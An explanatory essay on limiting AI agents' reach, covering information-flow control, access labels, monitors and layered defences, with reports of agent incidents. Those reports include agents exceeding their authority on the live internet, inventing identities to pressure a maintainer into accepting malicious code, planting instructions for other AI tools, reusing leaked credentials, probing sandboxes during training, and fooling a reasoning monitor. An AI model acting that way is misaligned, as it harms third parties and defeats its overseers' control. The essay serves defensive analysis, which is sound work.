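Costa and colleagues proved that their tracking method can enforce explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of secret data into public places. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the order of tool calls or from timing. The proof also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, but models usually generate text with some randomness.

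Garby and colleagues proved a stronger property for LLMbda, the small programming language in which they wrote Randori. Take two runs that differ only in data the observer may not see, and let μ₀(o) and μ₁(o) be the probabilities that they end with the observable output o. The theorem guarantees a single function ω such that, for every o,

μ₀(o) ≤ ω(o) and μ₁(o) ≤ ω(o), with Σ ω(o) ≤ 1

If both runs always finish, each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so both must equal ω and the observer learns nothing. If a run might not finish, the observer can still learn something from whether it does. A related theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can't be used to leak secrets.

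The proof assistant Lean has checked these proofs, and they cover every program in the language, including code that a model writes during a task. CaMeL has no comparable proof. The Lean-checked proofs still depend on developers labelling every source correctly and putting a check on every sensitive tool.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove properties of individual CaMeL plans before the plans run. Their system, CaMeLoT, turns a plan into a diagram of all its possible steps, and a program called a model checker tests the diagram against rules. For the report assistant, one rule might be that D1 never goes to Alice before the reviewer has seen it. If the plan could break a rule, the checker returns an example of how, and the planner tries again before any tool has run. CaMeLoT may reject safe plans because it assumes each loop could repeat any number of times. Rules that depend on actual values,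 such as who may read a particular record, still need CaMeL's checks while the plan runs.

### Early deployment

Microsoft has added information-flow control to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, and developers can turn it on in the settings. Microsoft also worked with GitHub on experimental support in the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI and in GitHub's MCP server. The Copilot version doesn't yet cover all of GitHub's tools or work with other MCP servers.

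The labels travel in a part of MCP messages reserved for extra information. Applications that don't recognise them can ignore them, and the protocol still works, but the protection is lost. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels and policies to existing servers, though someone still has to describe each tool's output, write a function that labels it, and write or choose a policy.

GitHub's server labels material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. This rule is simple to apply and would stop an issue in a public repository from leading an agent to publish private code. But if an employee pastes a customer's e-mail into a private issue, the server labels the customer's text as trusted. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a shared proposal for labels and policies.

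## The case for explicit limits, and where they fail

Narrow tokens, written policies, gateways and data labels all rest on the same argument:

1. Nobody can guarantee how a model will behave. An outsider may manipulate it, it may make a mistake, or it may pursue its goal by means that its user never approved.
2. A model can damage only what it can reach.
3. Components that work the same way however the model behaves can limit its reach.
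4. Whoever runs the model should therefore put such components around it.

The last step doesn't quite follow from the first three, because the limits also have to prevent more harm than they cause by blocking useful work. Much of the disagreement is about that balance. Dantuluri and Sundi make the argument in its purest form, treating the model as the part of the system most open to attack and writing that "security that depends on the model not being hijacked is not security". OpenAI and Anthropic also want external limits, but as one layer among several, including the model's own training.

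### Agents that overstepped without breaking a control

The Hugging Face intrusion supports the first premise, but the agents exploited software flaws, so one could blame the flaws. Tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in the same month give clearer evidence. AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs.

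| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These counts don't give a reliable rate for Mythos 5. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents reused accounts and materials that an earlier one had left on GitHub.

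In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success.

AISI had given the agents an internet connection for downloading tools, but it also let them register accounts, write to strangers and propose changes to other people's software. No agent broke out of its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but gave no guidance on how they could use the internet. The agents had authority over only a few simulated networks but could reach much of the public internet. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example,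 reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

AISI says the agents overstepped partly because the task was hard and, in some runs, because a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

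Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an "authority failure", because the agents used access they already had to do something nobody had authorised. He contrasts it with a "containment failure", in which agents defeat the controls, as they did at OpenAI. A stronger sandbox addresses only containment failures. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the conduct AISI reported "genie behavior".

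AISI then tested for the behaviour in a simulation, again with the classifiers off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the researchers first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. A run counted if the model completed a supply-chain attack, meaning it got malicious code into software that others use. AISI said on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra completed these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

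AISI also rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI calls the main limitation of the results.

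In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files. Help Net Security mentions the case in a single sentence and doesn't explain whether the agent broke a control or used access that the portal had left open.

Milder overstepping is common in security tests. According to The Decoder, all five models in another AISI study tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of their runs. They took shortcuts and sometimes did things the rules explicitly prohibited.

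### Whether better-behaved models would be enough

External limits matter less if training and instructions can make models stay within their authority. OpenAI comes closest to this view. Its system card for Astra calls alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) "the primary lever" for prevention, although the company is also tightening its access controls.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when the model ran with a production system prompt (its standing instructions) and harness (the software that connects it to its tools). The baseline runs used the lighter, generic prompts that OpenAI gives research models. OpenAI attributes the result to the Codex harness in one passage and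 the ChatGPT harness in another, and it doesn't report the underlying rates.

When Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clear instructions take almost no effort to write, so a company has good reason to include them.

A low rate may still be too high for a company that runs many agents. If a share p of runs ends in a compromise, the chance of at least one compromise in n independent runs is

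1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If half of all runs under the old instructions ended in a compromise, one per cent of that rate would be 0.5%. Over 1,200 runs, roughly the number of agents in the July attack, the company should then expect six compromises, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 400. The 50% is invented, and the 1 in 400 assumes that runs are independent, which may not be true, especially if the agents share a message board.

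Different tests of conduct also give conflicting results. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also ran both models on simulated coding tasks and counted flags for serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the exact figures.

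| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI: serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| AISI: completing a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looks much safer than Sol in the first two rows and much more dangerous in the third. All the results could be accurate, because the tests put the models in different situations. A company deciding what its own agent may access has to guess which test resembles the agent's work, and it may be that none of them do.

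New models do not always behave better than earlier ones. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though it did so rarely. Anthropic's results were more encouraging. In a simulated replication of the company's most serious incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation, but a 30% rate is still too high to justify broad access.

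One of Astra's 34 flags was for extracting a service credential and using it to read Slack messages. Socket notes that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, though it had fewer flags overall. Removing stray credentials would limit the harm from this behavior whether or not later training stops it.

The expected harm from a task is the chance that the agent misbehaves multiplied by the damage it can do. Training lowers the chance and access limits lower the damage, so a company that has improved one still gains from improving the other. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It still wants its models to behave well when isolation fails, because secure infrastructure is only one layer of defense.

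### Damage done through other people

The second premise depends on what counts as reach. AISI's agent had no permission to add code to the open-source project, but it tried to persuade the maintainer, who had permission, to do so. In the later simulation, according to Punto Informatico, Astra's false identities got a reviewer's approval.

So a person can become a confused deputy for an agent, much as an agent can become one for the writer of an invoice it reads. The access graph needs an edge from the agent to everyone who reads its messages and may act on them. It also needs edges to other AI systems, since AISI found that the agent had planted instructions where it expected automated coding tools to pick them up.

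The premise holds once these edges are included. But the calculation becomes almost useless for an agent with an open internet connection, because the agent can write to nearly anyone. Limiting whom an agent may contact therefore matters as much as limiting what it may open. The report assistant can write only to the reviewing agent, the finance manager and Alice, so its influence is much easier to check.

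### Attacks on the limits themselves

The third premise holds only if the component that enforces limits does not rely on what the agent says. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught its incidents. One kind, which reads the model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it wrongly concluded from that reasoning that the environment was a simulation. Although this monitor runs outside the model, its verdict still depends on what the model writes. A gateway that checks a recipient against a list does not have this weakness. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour.

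The component must also survive a direct attack, and Dantuluri and Sundi assume in their experiment that it does. On 1 December AISI published evidence that this assumption is becoming less safe for ordinary company networks. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with separate account directories for corporate, management and research systems. Each model started with a network connection but no account in those directories, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

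An administrator of such a directory can change other accounts' permissions, so a model that gets this far can remove many of the limits on itself. The test was easier than a real intrusion in some ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, one Windows protection was off, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result shows that a permission system is itself a target, but the NCSC warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

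OpenAI draws the conclusion that several independent controls should protect each security objective. If two layers fail with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability q₁q₂. Two layers that each fail 5% of the time would both fail 0.25% of the time. But if there is also a probability c that one event disables both, the total becomes

c + (1 − c)q₁q₂

With c at 1%, the result is about 1.25%, five times as high. An administrator account that can change both the gateway and the firewall would be such a shared weakness. These numbers apply to a single attempt, and a persistent agent may make thousands.

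Layers of protection also weaken over time. OpenAI notes that several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can together open an unintended gap. It recommends that companies continuously use their own AI agents to try to break the protections they rely on. This would find some gaps early, but companies would then have to contain the testing agents too.

The third premise is strongest when the component is small and separate and does one job, such as a mail gateway that allows a single recipient. It is weaker for a large network whose many parts share administrators.

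### What tight limits cost

Strict checks usually reduce how many ordinary tasks an agent completes. Employees who keep running into refusals tend to look for a token that grants broader access or approve requests without reading them.

Agents also look for ways around a limit. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files in Google Drive when the agent had no internet access. After working on it for a long time, the agent tried to reach the internet through the package service, but failed. OpenAI found that such probing was especially common when the expected tools were missing or broken. In some cases an agent completed its task this way and received a reward, which made it more likely to try it again. In one training run, the rate of probing rose as training went on.

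A limit that makes a task impossible, combined with a reward for finishing anyway, can teach an agent to look for a way past the limit. But removing the limit would not fix the faulty task. It would be better to check beforehand that the task is possible with the access allowed, as AISI now plans to do, and to let the agent report that it is stuck. In the fourth incident that Anthropic disclosed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task, though letting it stop would not have weakened security.

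OpenAI also found that agents given more reasoning effort were more likely to join the message board. Capping effort would reduce that risk, but it would also hurt performance most on hard tasks, which need the effort and are where agents are most useful.

### Tasks and abuses that nobody foresaw

Written rules can't cover everything. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people because the instruction seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. A list of prohibitions would have had to anticipate fake identities, pressure on a maintainer and instructions planted for other AI tools.

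A rule that allows only what it lists doesn't need this foresight. A network that allowed only downloads from a few tool repositories would have blocked the messages and the new accounts, whether or not anyone had thought of them. But whoever writes the list has to foresee every legitimate need. AISI opened the connection because a real attacker can search for any tool, and a short list would have made the test less realistic.

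The objection is therefore strongest for exploratory work. A fixed list does little harm to the twelve-record report, but the same restrictions might make a research agent useless. AISI is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges and will require a reason for each decision to grant internet access. This allows exceptions, but someone needs to review them before the next generation of models makes the original reasons obsolete.

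### Harm assembled from permitted steps

An agent that stays within a well-written policy can still do harm, for example by putting a false figure in a report it is allowed to edit. Limits can't prevent this without also blocking the agent's legitimate edits. They can keep an error from spreading, such as by barring the agent that drafts a payment from approving it, but someone still has to check the content.

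A series of actions can also cause harm even if each one looks innocent on its own. OpenAI warns that agents can combine credentials and permissions into attack paths that may not be apparent to someone assessing each weakness separately. At AISI, an agent researched a project's maintainers, opened accounts, posted comments and proposed a change to the code. Honest contributors routinely do all of these things on GitHub, so a gateway that judged each request separately would probably have allowed them.

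Some checks, such as shared counters and data labels, take earlier actions into account, but only for combinations that somebody has described. They can also lose this history when one agent finishes and another starts. AISI's later agents used accounts they had not created, so a history of only the current run would not have shown where those accounts came from.

Blocking one necessary step in a harmful plan is often easier than recognising the whole plan. AISI's agent needed new accounts to pose as several people. A network that blocked account registration would have stopped it, even if nobody had worked out what the accounts were for. This approach fails when the legitimate task also requires every step, or when the agent can find a substitute, such as a token someone else has left in public.

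### Fixed limits or limits that widen with good conduct

Many of the problems with explicit limits would ease if agents started with little access and got more as they proved reliable. The Institute for Security and Technology argues for a similar approach in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic held a new 24-hour alignment review before deploying Mythos Preview more widely inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only in later, monitored use. The institute concludes that control should centre on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. A company can set better limits once it has a record of an agent's actual work, because limits set on the first day are mostly guesses.

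How much a good record proves depends on what the agent could damage next. If an agent completes n tasks without causing harm, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Suppose each task is worth b to the company, and a new permission would let one failure cost L. Even at that highest plausible rate, the permission is worth granting if

3L/n < b, or n > 3L/b

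For a task worth $10 and a mistake that costs $100 to correct, 30 clean tasks are enough. If the permission would let the agent delete a production database at a cost of $1 million, the company would need 300,000.

The calculation also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones, that the model stays the same and that it behaves the same way with or without apparent oversight. A company that switches to a new model should at least partly reset the count. The assumption about oversight is the hardest to verify. In AISI's simulation, Astra's false identities first submitted harmless contributions, and the reviewer later approved the malicious one. The reviewer had in effect widened a limit in response to a record of good conduct.

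Fixed limits make more sense where a single failure would be very harmful or impossible to undo. Other limits can reasonably be relaxed once an agent has a record of good conduct. Shajari combines the two approaches by putting a fixed ceiling on an agent's changing authority. After a few dozen good reports, the finance manager might let the assistant choose its own reviewer from the company's approved agents. The ban on sending payroll records outside the company would stay, because no realistic number of good reports could show that the assistant will never be fooled.
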